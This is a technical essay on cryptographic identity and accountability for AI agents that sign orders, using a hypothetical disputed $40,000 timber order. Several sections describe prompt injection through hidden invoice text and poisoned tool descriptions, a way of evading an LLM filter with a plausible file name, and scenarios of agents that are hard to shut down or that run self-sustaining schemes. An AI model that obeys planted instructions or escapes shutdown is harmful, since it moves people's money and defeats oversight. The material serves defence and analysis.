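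A developer can steer the agent through its inputs and memory without changing its code. If the software firm can write to the agent's memory, an engineer can add a note that the workshop has run out of oak and wait for the agent to order some. The request would go through the attested code, so the agent would still have exclusive control of its key, but the engineer would have caused the order. To rule this out, the source code has to show who can instruct the agent or edit its memory. TEE_HEE kept its memory database inside the TEE for this reason. If each message were signed by its sender and kept in a log that the TEE protects from later edits, an investigator could also see where the note came from.

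The model provider can write the agent's decisions, as OpenRouter could have done for TEE_HEE. A developer might also influence the agent this way, for example by renting a modified model and pointing the agent to it. The best evidence that this did not happen is an attestation from a confidential GPU that covers the model's weights and is linked to the order. Without that, the merchant has to rely on the provider's records of which model replied. Those records at least come from someone other than the software firm.

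For a key service, the merchant should ask how many servers an attacker would need to compromise and who owns them. Splitting the root key among five servers does not protect against the software firm if the firm owns all five, because an owner with physical access can attack a TEE. The servers' attestations show what software they run but not who owns them, so the merchant also needs contracts or audit reports.

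Account resets can let the software firm bypass the key. Suppose the firm tells the certificate authority that the agent has lost its key, and the authority certifies a new one under the same name. The firm can then sign orders as the agent without using x. The authority should require a new attestation for any replacement key and publish every certificate in a log that the furniture maker can check for unexpected ones. dstack protects web addresses in a similar way, by restricting which authorities may issue certificates for an address and watching public logs for unauthorised ones. Zhou and colleagues accept that this won't prevent every attack on the domain name system, but it should make attacks visible.

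### Key encumbrance and hidden partners

A program in a TEE can also give different people different rights to one key. Researchers call this key encumbrance: hardware holds the key and enforces conditions on its use. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a cryptocurrency wallet built this way. A policy inside the TEE determines who may sign what and who may update the policy. The owner could rent the wallet to somebody for a week, or several people could pool their money in what looks like one person's account. The signatures look like any others, so the blockchain shows no direct trace of the arrangement.

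Austgen and colleagues wanted to show how many systems wrongly assume that each key has a single controller. For example, a project may give its early users tokens that they are not allowed to sell. A user can get around this by selling the right to use the wallet, because the tokens never move. Encumbered wallets also make vote buying easier, because they can force the seller to vote as agreed, which a buyer normally can't be sure of. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) includes working code for such secret vote buying in organisations that vote with cryptocurrency tokens.

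A TEE also uses encumbrance to exclude a developer, because a policy can allow only the agent's code to request signatures. But a policy can also secretly give someone else access. Suppose the software firm's program accepts requests from the agent all day and from one of the firm's engineers between two and three in the morning. A certificate could accurately state that the key is non-exportable and the TEE is genuine, but the merchant would still be unable to distinguish an oak order written by the engineer from one written by the agent.

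The merchant can detect this only if somebody has checked the full policy. Reading the source code may not be enough, because the program could load its policy from a separate file after the TEE has measured the code. So the attestation must also cover the policy, including who can change it. The person named in the policy may also have an encumbered key, with partners of their own. For the oak order, the safest policy gives no human the right to request a signature.

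### Proofs of complete knowledge

In systems such as elections, nobody should be able to hand over part of their key. Cryptographers' countermeasure is a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that some person knows the whole key, or could have learned it, so a TEE cannot be limiting how they use it.

The method uses a weakness in the signature equation s = k + ex. If a signer answers two different challenges e₁ and e₂ with the same secret number k, anyone who sees both answers can calculate the private key x = (s₁ − s₂)/(e₁ − e₂), so signers normally never reuse k. In simplified form, a proof of complete knowledge makes the prover compute answers to a huge number of challenges with the same k and hash each one, looking for a rare result such as a hash that starts with many zeros. The prover publishes only the answer that produced this result, so the checker cannot calculate x, but whoever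 did the hashing saw many answers and could have calculated it.

The proof assumes that a TEE is too slow to do all this hashing itself, so the TEE has to pass most of the answers to faster machines outside, which exposes x. Honest users then need fast machines too, and the earlier designs suggested old Bitcoin-mining hardware. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) instead requires the hashes to be computed one after another, which takes far fewer hashes and might work on standard hardware. It also offers a memory-intensive variant for better protection against TEEs. It is unclear how well this would work against a modern confidential virtual machine, which can have nearly the speed and memory of an ordinary server.

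Proofs of complete knowledge can't help the merchant in the oak dispute. *DAO Decentralization* points out that an encumbered wallet loses its guarantee if its private key ever leaks, so a properly built one cannot produce such a proof. If there were a proof for the agent's key, premise 1 would be in doubt, because someone outside the chip could have learned x. The merchant has to examine the attested code and policy to rule out a hidden partner.

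### Whether to exclude the developer

Excluding the developer makes it much harder for the furniture maker to claim that an engineer signed the order. It also protects an honest software firm, which otherwise has no good way to prove that the order didn't come from an employee or a hacker with an employee's login. Nous Research says a promise not to interfere is worth little, because people who have seen a password can't deliberately forget it and outsiders can't check whether they use it.

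The main objection is that agents make mistakes that somebody has to correct. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that cryptocurrency makes this harder, because no bank can freeze an agent's account or reverse its payments. Marino and Juels worry especially about agents running on decentralised networks of TEEs, because such agents may be impossible to disable. In their main scenario, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings and the agent launches a pyramid scheme that nobody can shut down.

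Marino and Juels also cite real losses. An agent named Lobstar Wilde meant to send a $100 tip but sent tokens worth $450,000, and an attacker injected a command that made another agent, AIxbt, send about $100,000. These cases are better evidence against irreversible payments than against excluding developers, because the developers could not have recovered the money even if they had held the keys. But they did need to be able to prevent the next loss, and excluding developers can make that harder. If TEE_HEE had started posting insults, its developers could have switched it off, but until the credentials were released, they couldn't have installed a corrected version and kept the same account.

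*AESP* (2026) proposes a compromise in which agents make their own transactions at machine speed, within limits that humans set and cryptography enforces. It also notes that no existing system shows how much delay and inconvenience such control causes, or how many false alarms.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the developer keeps some powers and loses others. It is enough for the merchant's evidence that the developer cannot sign as the agent or change its code alone. To limit the damage from a faulty agent, the developer needs to be able to stop it immediately, but can then wait for other people to approve the correction. This is slower than letting an engineer fix the agent directly. The delay seems reasonable for an agent that signs $40,000 orders, but would probably not be worthwhile for one that only drafts emails.

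### Stopping an agent without its key

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) separates an AI agent's ability to make decisions from its ability to keep running without interference. A wallet provides neither, because the operator can still shut down the server or the model. Even so, companies that sell these wallets often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous.

People who cannot sign as an agent can still stop it. The software firm can cut the power. The certificate authority can revoke the agent's certificate, so that merchants who check for revocation will refuse its orders. The attested code can also be written to refuse all further requests once it receives a stop command signed by the furniture maker. An engineer who misused this command could halt the agent but couldn't order oak. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that anyone dealing with an agent find out who can pause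 it, revoke its access or dispute its actions.

Revoking an agent's certificate does not stop the agent from spending from an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet, because a blockchain accepts any valid signature and does not check certificates. It is safer to keep the agent's money in a smart contract that lets a human freeze payments but not make them. The contract has to be in place before the agent gets the money.

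Agents would be much harder to stop if they could pay for their own servers and restart elsewhere. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents may soon be able to sustain themselves without human involvement. Exclusive control of a wallet would help such an agent, because no human could take its money. But a key bound to one chip would limit the agent, because if somebody switched off that machine, a copy on another machine could not use the key. Portable keys, such as those dstack provides, remove this limit, so the key service needs a way to refuse the key to an agent whose operator has stopped it.

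A developer who cannot use an agent's key may still be able to stop the agent, and that can affect a dispute. Suppose a furniture maker's agent orders oak, notices that the workshop already has plenty, and prepares a cancellation. If an engineer switches off the machine before the agent sends it, the order stands, even though the engineer signed nothing. The furniture maker could also falsely claim that this happened, so an independent party should record when the machine stopped and who stopped it.

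## Who can make the key sign

Even if the key x has never left its chip, only one agent instance uses it, and no engineer can reach it, the furniture maker can still agree that its agent signed the oak order but say that somebody tricked the agent into signing. Premise 4 is meant to rule this out, but the chip provides no evidence for that premise because it signs whatever reaches it through a valid session.

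### The confused deputy

Suppose the furniture maker asks its agent to check and pay the month's invoices. One invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to order $40,000 of oak from the usual merchant before paying. A person wouldn't see it, but the agent's software extracts all the text and passes it to the model. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may treat the hidden instruction as part of its task. If it does, it writes the order and requests a signature. The session is open, the agent has permission to use the key, and the request is in the right format, so the chip signs.

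Security engineers call the agent in this story a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of somebody who has none. The merchant now has a valid signature on an order that nobody at the furniture maker wanted. Because the merchant profits from the sale, it could have planted the text itself, so the furniture maker's excuse is not absurd.

Sambrook and Sovio argue that putting the key in hardware changes this attack but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who can't read the key has to get the agent to use it. The attacker can plant text in content the agent reads, such as the invoice, or in the description the agent reads to learn how a tool works. Whoever controls an MCP server writes its tool descriptions and could add an instruction to sign a particular file first.

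Hardware helps the defender in one way, by forcing an attacker who works through the agent to use the chip for every signature. Software that passes requests to the chip can therefore inspect each one.

### Five layers in front of the chip

The signing service that Sambrook and Sovio built at Huawei has five layers:

1. Registration: the operator registers the agent in advance, with a list of the tools it may call. Unregistered programs cannot open a session.
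2. Session: each conversation gets a short-lived encrypted token containing the agent's identity, a maximum number of signatures, an expiry time and the user's exact request. The service stores the request before the agent reads anything from outside, and the agent cannot change it later.
3. Fixed rules: the service checks the tool against the list, counts signatures, and flags any session in which the agent has fetched outside content. If the operator has supplied the hash of the document it wants signed, the service compares that hash with the hash of what the agent submits.
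4. Language-model filter: a second, smaller model compares the user's request with a short description of the proposed signature, including the file's name and size. It can approve the request, block it or mark it as unsure. It never receives the document's text, so instructions planted there cannot reach it.
5. Hardware: the chip signs requests that have passed the other layers.

The service sends a signing request to a human for a decision if it has flagged the session, if the filter's result is inconclusive, or if the operator supplied no hash in advance. If the human doesn't answer in time, the service rejects the request.

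The hash comparison gives the strongest protection. Suppose a manager at the furniture maker approves a $4,000 order for screws and registers its hash through an interface that the agent cannot use. The agent then reads the invoice with the planted line and submits the oak order instead. The hashes differ, so the service rejects the order in under a millisecond, no matter how persuasive the planted text was. Sambrook and Sovio suggest doing the same for payments by fixing the amount and the recipient before the agent reads an invoice.

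This protection works only if the manager knows the exact order in advance, so the agent does little except deliver it. An agent that compares prices and chooses a supplier can't work this way, because the order doesn't exist until the agent has read the suppliers' pages.

### Results of the injection trials

Sambrook and Sovio tested the service in 12 scenarios, which combined three user tasks with four attacker goals. They ran each scenario four times with each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), both with and without the five layers, for 144 trials in each condition. They told the models in the system prompt to follow all instructions, so that the models' resistance to attacks would not hide the effect of the service. In every protected trial, the operator had supplied the correct hash in advance.

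The trials without the layers used two baselines. For three of the goals, the agent still had a hardware key, but the checks in front of it were turned off. For the fourth goal, stealing the key, the agent had access to a private key stored in an ordinary file.

| Attacker's goal | Baseline | Trials | Successes in the baseline | Successes with all five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a different document signed (two goals) | Hardware key without checks | 72 | 16 (22.2%) | 0 |
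| Get a document signed before the real task starts | Hardware key without checks | 36 | 2 (5.6%) | 0 |
| Read out the private key | Key in an ordinary file | 36 | 8 (22.2%) | 0 |
| All goals | Mixed | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | 0 |

The headline fall from 18.1% to 0% combines two improvements. Moving the key into hardware stopped the thefts because there was no longer a key file to read. The agent still signed the wrong document in 18 of the 108 trials that used a hardware key without checks. Adding the hash comparison stopped those attacks.

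No attack succeeded in the 144 protected trials, so the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate with protection extends up to 2.6%. The interval is weak evidence about new kinds of attack, because the trials repeat only 12 scenarios. For document substitution, the way the hash comparison works is better evidence than the statistics, since a different document always fails the comparison unless somebody has broken the hash function or the service.

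A model's own resistance is a much less reliable defence. A fourth model, Minimax-M27, followed the planted instructions in only one of 48 baseline trials, so Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the main result. But gpt-oss-120b followed them 14.6% of the time in the main trials and 21.7% in an earlier run through a different hosting company. A furniture maker that relies on its model to resist such instructions could lose some of that protection if the host changes, even if its own software stays the same.

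Planted tool descriptions gave similar results. When Sambrook and Sovio wrote descriptions that redirected a signature to another file, two of the models complied in 17 of 18 trials, and the third never did. None of the attacks succeeded when a hash was supplied in advance.

### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

If the furniture maker tells its agent to go through the inbox and order whatever the workshop needs, nobody can supply a hash, so the service can rely only on the language-model filter and the human.

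An attacker can evade the filter by using the planted text to choose a plausible file name. In one test, the user asked for a signature on contract.txt, and the attack substituted appendix_b.txt. With every other check off, the attack succeeded 54 times without the filter and never in 60 trials with it. Sambrook and Sovio then renamed the substitute contract_v2_final_approved.txt, and the filter blocked none of 60 trials. The attack succeeded in 44 of them, compared with 45 of 60 without the filter. The remaining attacks presumably failed because the agent did not follow the planted instructions. The filter also failed when the user's request named no document, because it had nothing to compare the file name with.

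Sambrook and Sovio report this failure prominently and don't rely on the filter for security. They keep it because it saves some interruptions by blocking crude attacks before they reach a person. For open-ended tasks, they guarantee that a human decides.

The experiments did not test whether the human approver would decide well. In the open-ended attack trials, planted tool descriptions succeeded in 56 of 60 attempts without protection and in none once the service required human approval. But no person reviewed these requests, and the service refused them after waiting for an answer and receiving none. In the matching test of legitimate work, a script approved the request. The results show that the service reliably stops and requests approval, but how often attacks succeed after that depends on the person.

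Most of the experiments also used SoftHSM, the program that imitates an HSM. The service passed its functional tests on a real TPM, but Sambrook and Sovio did not repeat the attacks on it. They expect the same results because the checks don't depend on the chip, and this expectation is reasonable for attacks through text. The real chip was much slower, taking about a third of a second per signature. When 20 agents shared it, 67 of 100 signing requests failed, nearly all because the sessions had expired or used up their quotas. That would rarely matter for a firm that places a few large orders a day.

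Two other weaknesses matter more to the merchant. The service writes an ordinary log that an administrator could edit, so the log is poor evidence of which checks a request passed. The chip also does not require the checks, so standard tools such as Git can skip the first four layers by sending requests directly to it through PKCS#11. Sambrook and Sovio therefore warn that a key used by the agent must never be available to such tools on a machine where the agent can run commands. An attestation that x is non-exportable does not show whether a firm has followed this advice.

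### Mandates and approvals in the Agent Authenticator

A hash fixes the exact document, but a purchasing agent needs looser limits, such as which merchants it may buy from and how much it may spend. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator sets these limits with mandates signed by a human. Its central component, a background program separate from the agent, controls the hardware keys and checks every request.

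The authenticator creates a different key for each service. The furniture maker's agent would have one key for the timber merchant and another for its bank, so a signature made for the merchant is useless at the bank. The runtime, the software that launches the agent and manages its network connections, reads the service's address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator, much as a browser does for a passkey. If planted text sends the agent to a fake copy of the merchant's website, the authenticator has no key for that address and can't sign in. The model can't override this, because it never supplies the address.

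This prevents phishing, but the planted oak order goes to the real merchant, so only the mandate can stop it. A mandate lists:

- the agent's key and the minimum security level of its hardware on the AL0–AL3 scale
- the services the agent may use and the actions it may take there
- the actions that need a human's approval each time
- whether the agent may pass authority to other agents
- the expiry date

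The manager signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey. The authenticator hashes the mandate and uses the hash in place of the random challenge a passkey normally signs, so existing phones and security keys can sign mandates without modification. The merchant stores the mandate when the agent registers.

For each later order, the authenticator checks the mandate and then signs data that includes the merchant's address, a fresh challenge from the merchant, the mandate's hash and the order itself. Two flags in this data record whether the order is within the mandate and whether a human approved it individually. If the mandate requires individual approval, the authenticator sends a summary of the order to the manager's phone, and the manager's passkey signs a hash of the data. The approval is valid only for that order.

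An agent that hands work to a sub-agent can give it only part of its own authority. If the furniture maker's agent may spend $10,000 at three merchants until December, it could let a sub-agent spend $2,000 at one of them until Friday. It could not add a fourth merchant, extend the date or accept weaker hardware. A chain of sub-agents therefore can't gain authority that the manager never granted.

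Suppose the mandate allows timber orders up to $5,000 and requires the manager's approval above that. The planted $40,000 order would go to the manager's phone, where the manager should reject it. But an attacker who knows or guesses the limit could plant a $4,900 order, which the authenticator would sign without anyone's approval. Eight such orders would cost $39,200, so the mandate should also limit the total. The signed mandate is good evidence that an order was within the agent's authority, but it doesn't show whether someone tricked the agent into placing it, because a planted order below the limit looks the same as a genuine one.

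Ganesan's system is still only a design, so his claim that it would have blocked the Shai-Hulud worm is a judgement based on incident reports. That claim depends partly on people refusing to approve infected packages. Merchants would also have to support the design or a compatible standard. If a merchant accepts only API keys, the authenticator can use one for the agent without exposing it to the model, but the merchant gets no signed order.

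### Custody in a security kernel

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) proposes a broader system that controls everything an agent reads, remembers, does and signs. A component called the Agent Kernel holds the agent's private key and performs all signing. The agent receives only a handle, as with PKCS#11. Despite its name, the Agent Kernel is a layer on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux.

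The system limits an agent's permissions to the overlap of what the developer declared, what the operator allowed, and what the current context permits. If the software firm's agent can place orders up to $100,000 and the furniture maker allows $50,000, the limit is $50,000. The context could add further restrictions, such as forbidding orders based on text from an unverified website. To support this, Zou and colleagues label all incoming text with its source and keep the label when the text enters the agent's memory. An order based on the hinge supplier's invoice would still have the invoice's low trust rating a week later.

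The labels' main advantage over a mandate is that they track whose text led to an order, while a mandate only limits what the agent may order. This could help the authenticator catch a planted $4,900 order. However, the labels depend on the system correctly identifying which text led to which memory, and Zou and colleagues concede that an attacker could write text designed to confuse this step.

AgentKernel can store the private key in a file, in the operating system's key store or, optionally, in a TEE. Zou and colleagues say that the key never leaves the Agent Kernel and that its signatures make an agent's actions non-repudiable. If the key is in a file, that claim depends on the operating system blocking everyone else's access to the file, so only the TEE option comes close to satisfying premise 1. Zou and colleagues also allow operators to embed the Agent Kernel in the agent's own software,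 although they criticise rival systems for running their checks in the same process as the agent.

The Agent Kernel gives sub-agents their authority. It checks that a child's permissions do not exceed its parent's, limits the length of the delegation chain, and cancels every descendant's identity when somebody revokes the parent's. In Ganesan's design, authority starts with a mandate signed by a named person, which gives the merchant clearer evidence of who agreed to what.

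Zou and colleagues report no measurements of AgentKernel's speed or resistance to attack, and they leave formal security proofs for later work. The Huawei service is the only one of these three designs with experimental results.

### Which program sent the request

A signing service must also distinguish the agent's requests from those of other programs on the same machine. Malware on the furniture maker's server could, for example, request a signature on an oak order. The chip can't identify which program sent a command, and according to Ganesan, most desktop operating systems can't provide a signed statement of which process requested a signature.

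His authenticator therefore signs only for processes that it launched itself. It relies on the operating system's record of which process started which, and on signed program code where the system supports it. Malware that arrived by another route would fail this check. But coding agents constantly start other programs, and if an agent installs an infected software package, the package's installation script is a descendant of the agent, so a check based on ancestry alone would probably accept it. The mandate would limit what the script could sign, but the merchant would have a valid signature from a program that the model never controlled.

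An administrator on the host can defeat the check by altering the authenticator's memory, changing the operating system's records, or sending commands directly to a TPM. All three designs exclude this attacker. Sambrook and Sovio do not consider a compromised operating system, Ganesan excludes administrators on developers' machines, and Zou and colleagues trust the host's operating system. This exclusion is sensible for a company protecting itself against outsiders. In the oak dispute, though, the administrator probably works for the furniture maker or the software firm, and either company might want to place an order and blame the agent.

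Running the agent and the signing service in the same TEE removes most of this problem, if the TEE runs nothing else and its hardware is sound. The measurement then covers both programs, and the administrator cannot insert requests between them. Ganesan suggests isolating agents on ordinary computers in lightweight virtual machines, each with its own attestation.

Human approval on a separate phone also helps, because an administrator on the server cannot produce the manager's passkey signature. But the administrator may be able to trick the manager into producing it. A passkey signs a hash, which a person cannot interpret, so the manager relies on the accompanying summary. An altered authenticator could send a summary for $40 of glue with the hash of a $40,000 oak order. To prevent this, an app on the phone should receive the full order, display it, and calculate the hash itself.

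### Approval fatigue

Each of these designs sends some difficult cases to a person, and people often approve requests they should refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a scenario close to the furniture maker's. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable and the file has an ordinary name, so the reviewer can find the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

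They recruited 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions about this and similar scenarios. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
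| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same information, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly made fewer mistakes when they had more information. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helps, because after adjustment the results could be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse than with the full log. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

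In the Huawei service's open-ended trials, 93% of malicious requests prompted by planted tool descriptions reached the human approval step. If real people approved them at the same rates, between 24% and 55%, the attacks would succeed roughly 23% to 51% of the time instead of never. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different tasks, but it shows how much the 0% result depends on nobody approving the requests.

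Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these extra actions. Some were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everybody allowed. Excluding that call, the rate was still about 32%.

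Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of the extra actions. Overall, this group blocked fewer extra actions than the people who reviewed each action individually, though it is unclear why. The result suggests that many managers would write mandates that send most decisions back to themselves, but it may not carry over fully because a mandate can be much more specific than "ask before spending money".

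Neither experiment measured fatigue over weeks of use. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, and in Hossain and colleagues' study unsafe requests were far more common than they would be at work. A manager who has approved 300 genuine orders in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files in everyday use, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain the action's effect. For example, a user asked to approve running a script called setup.py cannot learn from the request what the script does. A passkey makes automatic approval harder because it requires a physical gesture each time, but a tired manager can still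 tap the phone without reading, or sign a broader mandate to stop the prompts.

Fewer and better prompts should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a method that interrupts users only for risky actions, but reports finding no commercial product that used this method. Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. With one agent, the monitor cut runs with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. The monitor needs a complete and trustworthy record of what the agent did, so it would have to run outside the agent's control.

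The furniture maker could sensibly set firm limits on small orders, automatically track where each order came from, and require a manager's approval for the few large ones. That approval benefits the merchant even if the manager was careless. If the manager's own passkey signed the $40,000 order, then to dispute it the furniture maker would have to claim that somebody tricked the manager as well as its agent.

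## What a signature proves in a dispute

If the furniture maker still refuses to pay, the merchant has to rely on premise 5, that a judge can check the other four from the surviving evidence.

The merchant's lawyer will probably argue that a digital signature provides non-repudiation. Engineers and lawyers mean different things by that term, and both sometimes confuse it with weaker properties.

### Six properties of a signed order

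| Property | What it means for the oak order | What a valid signature contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody changed the order after signing | Establishes it |
| Authenticity | The order came from the holder of the private key x | Establishes it, if nobody else can use x |
| Attribution | A particular agent, acting for a particular company, produced the order | Part of the evidence, along with certificates, attestation and logs |
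| Accountability | Some person or company has to answer for the order | Nothing by itself, because this depends on law or contract |
| Technical non-repudiation | Others hold enough evidence that an informed outsider would not believe a denial | Part of the evidence |
| Legal non-repudiation | A court will hold the furniture maker to the order | Something for the court to weigh against any defence |

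ISO/IEC 13888, the international standard for non-repudiation, describes it as a service that generates, keeps and checks evidence for settling disputes about whether an event happened. A signature is only one way to generate that evidence, and part of the standard uses shared secrets instead. A MAC between the furniture maker and the merchant can't settle their dispute, because either of them could have made it, so the standard has a trusted third party vouch for each message. A judge can believe the third party because it has no stake in the result.

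A signed order shows who sent it, but not that anybody received it. This could hurt the furniture maker if its agent cancels the oak order and the merchant claims that the cancellation never arrived. Jianying Zhou and Dieter Gollmann addressed the problem in *A Fair Non-repudiation Protocol* (1996), which gives each side evidence about the other. In outline, it works like this:

1. The agent encrypts the cancellation with a one-time key and sends the merchant the signed ciphertext.
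2. The merchant, who can't read it yet, returns a signed receipt.
3. The agent gives the one-time key to a trusted third party, which publishes it with its own signature.
4. Both sides fetch the published key. The merchant can now read the cancellation, and the agent can prove that the merchant had everything needed to read it.

Neither side gains by stopping early, since the agent keeps the one-time key until it has a receipt, and the receipt is useless until the key is public. But the protocol can't make the merchant take part, and a merchant who suspects a cancellation has a good reason to refuse. The furniture maker would do better to agree in advance that a cancellation counts once it reaches a named third party.

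*Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment* (2000), by Adrian McCullagh and William Caelli, compares the technical and legal meanings of non-repudiation. In law, a person can always dispute a signature as forged, or as genuine but obtained through fraud or undue pressure. The party relying on the signature normally has to prove that it is genuine. McCullagh and Caelli objected that engineers' definitions either moved this burden to the alleged signer or removed the right to deny the signature altogether. A technical standard has no authority to do either. The furniture maker's story about the planted invoice resembles the old defence of fraud, except that a program was deceived rather than a person.

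X.509, the standard format for certificates, lets a certificate list what its key is for. One of the listed purposes was once called "nonRepudiation", but later editions of the standard call it "contentCommitment", meaning that the signer intends to commit to the content of what it signs. The newer name is more modest because it describes the purpose of the signature without implying how a dispute would be settled.

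An agent signs a random challenge at login without reading it. If it uses the same key and format for logins and orders, a dishonest service could send it the hash of an order for oak instead of a random number and get back a signed order. The furniture maker can prevent this by using separate keys and having the authority mark only the ordering key for content commitment.

### Why signatures do not give a complete record

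The judge may need much more evidence than the order. To decide whether somebody tricked the agent, an investigator has to see which invoice the agent read, what its sub-agents did, and whether it tried to cancel the order.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, define non-repudiation for a whole session of an agent's work. Most of their paper is about proving that a scientist's reported numbers came from a real experiment, but they extend the idea to agents. Somebody first designates which actions must be accounted for, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the launch of sub-agents. The log must then have an entry for every designated action that takes place, and each entry must bind together three things:

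- the identity of the agent that acted
- the content of the action, meaning its inputs and outputs as observed at the time
- the position of the action in the session

After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, may be able to deny or alter any of these without a checker rejecting the log and locating the altered entry.

Signatures can protect individual entries without ensuring that every action has one. If an agent takes 60 actions and signs 57 of them, all 57 signatures verify, and a verifier can't tell from them that three are missing.

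The furniture maker may need a complete log even more than the merchant, who already has the signed order. If the log covers everything the chip has ever signed and the oak order isn't in it, the signature was made somewhere else, so somebody must have a copy of x. The missing entry doesn't prove this if the log may have gaps.

Keita and Homan require completeness "by construction", which means no action can take effect until it has been logged. An instruction in the agent's prompt to record everything doesn't qualify, because a bug or a dishonest operator could still keep an action out of the log. Their tool, K-Veritas, puts a recorder between the agent and its tools, and the recorder writes each entry before it lets the action through.

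The guarantee covers only the designated actions. If the log records shell commands but not the network requests those commands make, a script can order oak and leave one entry showing that the agent ran setup.py. Someone can also start the agent without the recorder and leave no log. K-Veritas is ordinary software, and Keita and Homan concede that it can't withstand an attacker who controls the operating system.

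A hardware key can close part of this gap. If the merchant accepts only orders the chip has signed, and the one program allowed to use the chip always writes a log entry before each signature, every accepted order has an entry. This doesn't cover the invoices the agent read or the emails it sent, because those actions need no signature.

### Hash chains and independent witnesses

K-Veritas protects its log with a hash chain. A server signs an opening statement that contains the session's identity, its start time and the list of designated actions, and the hash of this statement is the first link, ℓ₀. Each entry eⱼ then gets a link

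ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁),

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data end to end. When the session closes, the server signs the final link. If entry 42 is the oak order and somebody deletes it, entry 43 no longer has the right link before it. Its own link changes, and so does every later one, including the final link that the server signed.

This protects the log only after the session closes. Until then, the server has signed only the opening statement, so an operator who controls the recorder can rewrite the oak entry and recompute the later links in a fraction of a second. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) points out that a hash chain alone also doesn't prevent truncation or equivocation. Truncation means dropping the newest entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. Equivocation means keeping two chains and showing different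 ones to different people.

The remedy is to give the latest link to other people while the log is growing. Ganesan builds this into the Agent Authenticator. Each time the authenticator signs or refuses a request, it records the agent, mandate, action, target and outcome. It signs these records with a separate evidence key that the agent can't use, and it replaces that key regularly so that a thief who steals the current one can't forge records from earlier periods.

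Every signed request includes the latest link. If a glue supplier receives an order just after the oak order, the link in it depends on the oak order, but the supplier can't read the oak order from it. If the furniture maker later shows the judge a log without the oak order, the log's links won't match the one on the glue supplier's order.

The merchant may not know who the other suppliers are, so Ganesan's authenticator also registers its latest link from time to time with a transparency service. This is an independent party that can add entries to its log but can't remove them undetected. Most such services hash their entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until one root hash remains. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the service needs only about 20 hashes. It can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's. A dishonest service could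 still show different roots to different people, so independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive.

Hashes of short, predictable records can leak information. Sokolov warns that someone who can guess the supplier and the amount can hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Adding a secret random value to each record before hashing prevents this, but the furniture maker must keep the value and be able to show it to a judge.

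Ganesan describes his records as tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. An administrator can stop the authenticator, but that also stops its heartbeat, a signed message it sends at regular intervals. The merchant could prove that the record has a gap from 2:00 to 2:40 a.m., but not what the agent did during it, and a crash would leave the same gap as a cover-up. The merchant's contract with the furniture maker should therefore provide for gaps, for example by presuming that any order signed during one is genuine. Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, appear in the log only if the agent's own runtime reports them, and the authenticator labels these entries as runtime-reported.

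### The self-report problem

Even a complete and unaltered log can be false. The program that acts usually also writes the record, so a modified version could order oak but record an order for glue. Sokolov calls this the self-report limitation. A signature shows that the record was signed with a key the program holds, but not which version of the program was running when it signed.

Sokolov's draft, an individual proposal to the IETF, would tie each record to an attestation of the machine. The record includes hashes of the mandate, the action, the outcome and the attestation evidence. The tie has to work in both directions, so the statement the hardware signs must also include the outcome's hash. Otherwise, somebody could attach a new outcome to old but genuine evidence about the machine.

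Sokolov tested the hardware side of this with a simulated TPM and Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison accepted the expected evidence and rejected evidence with a different outcome or a single altered byte. But its standard TPM checks did not compare the nonce in the evidence with the one for the current session, so it could have accepted an old statement as new. A merchant who leaves attestation to a specialist should ask whether the specialist's software makes this comparison.

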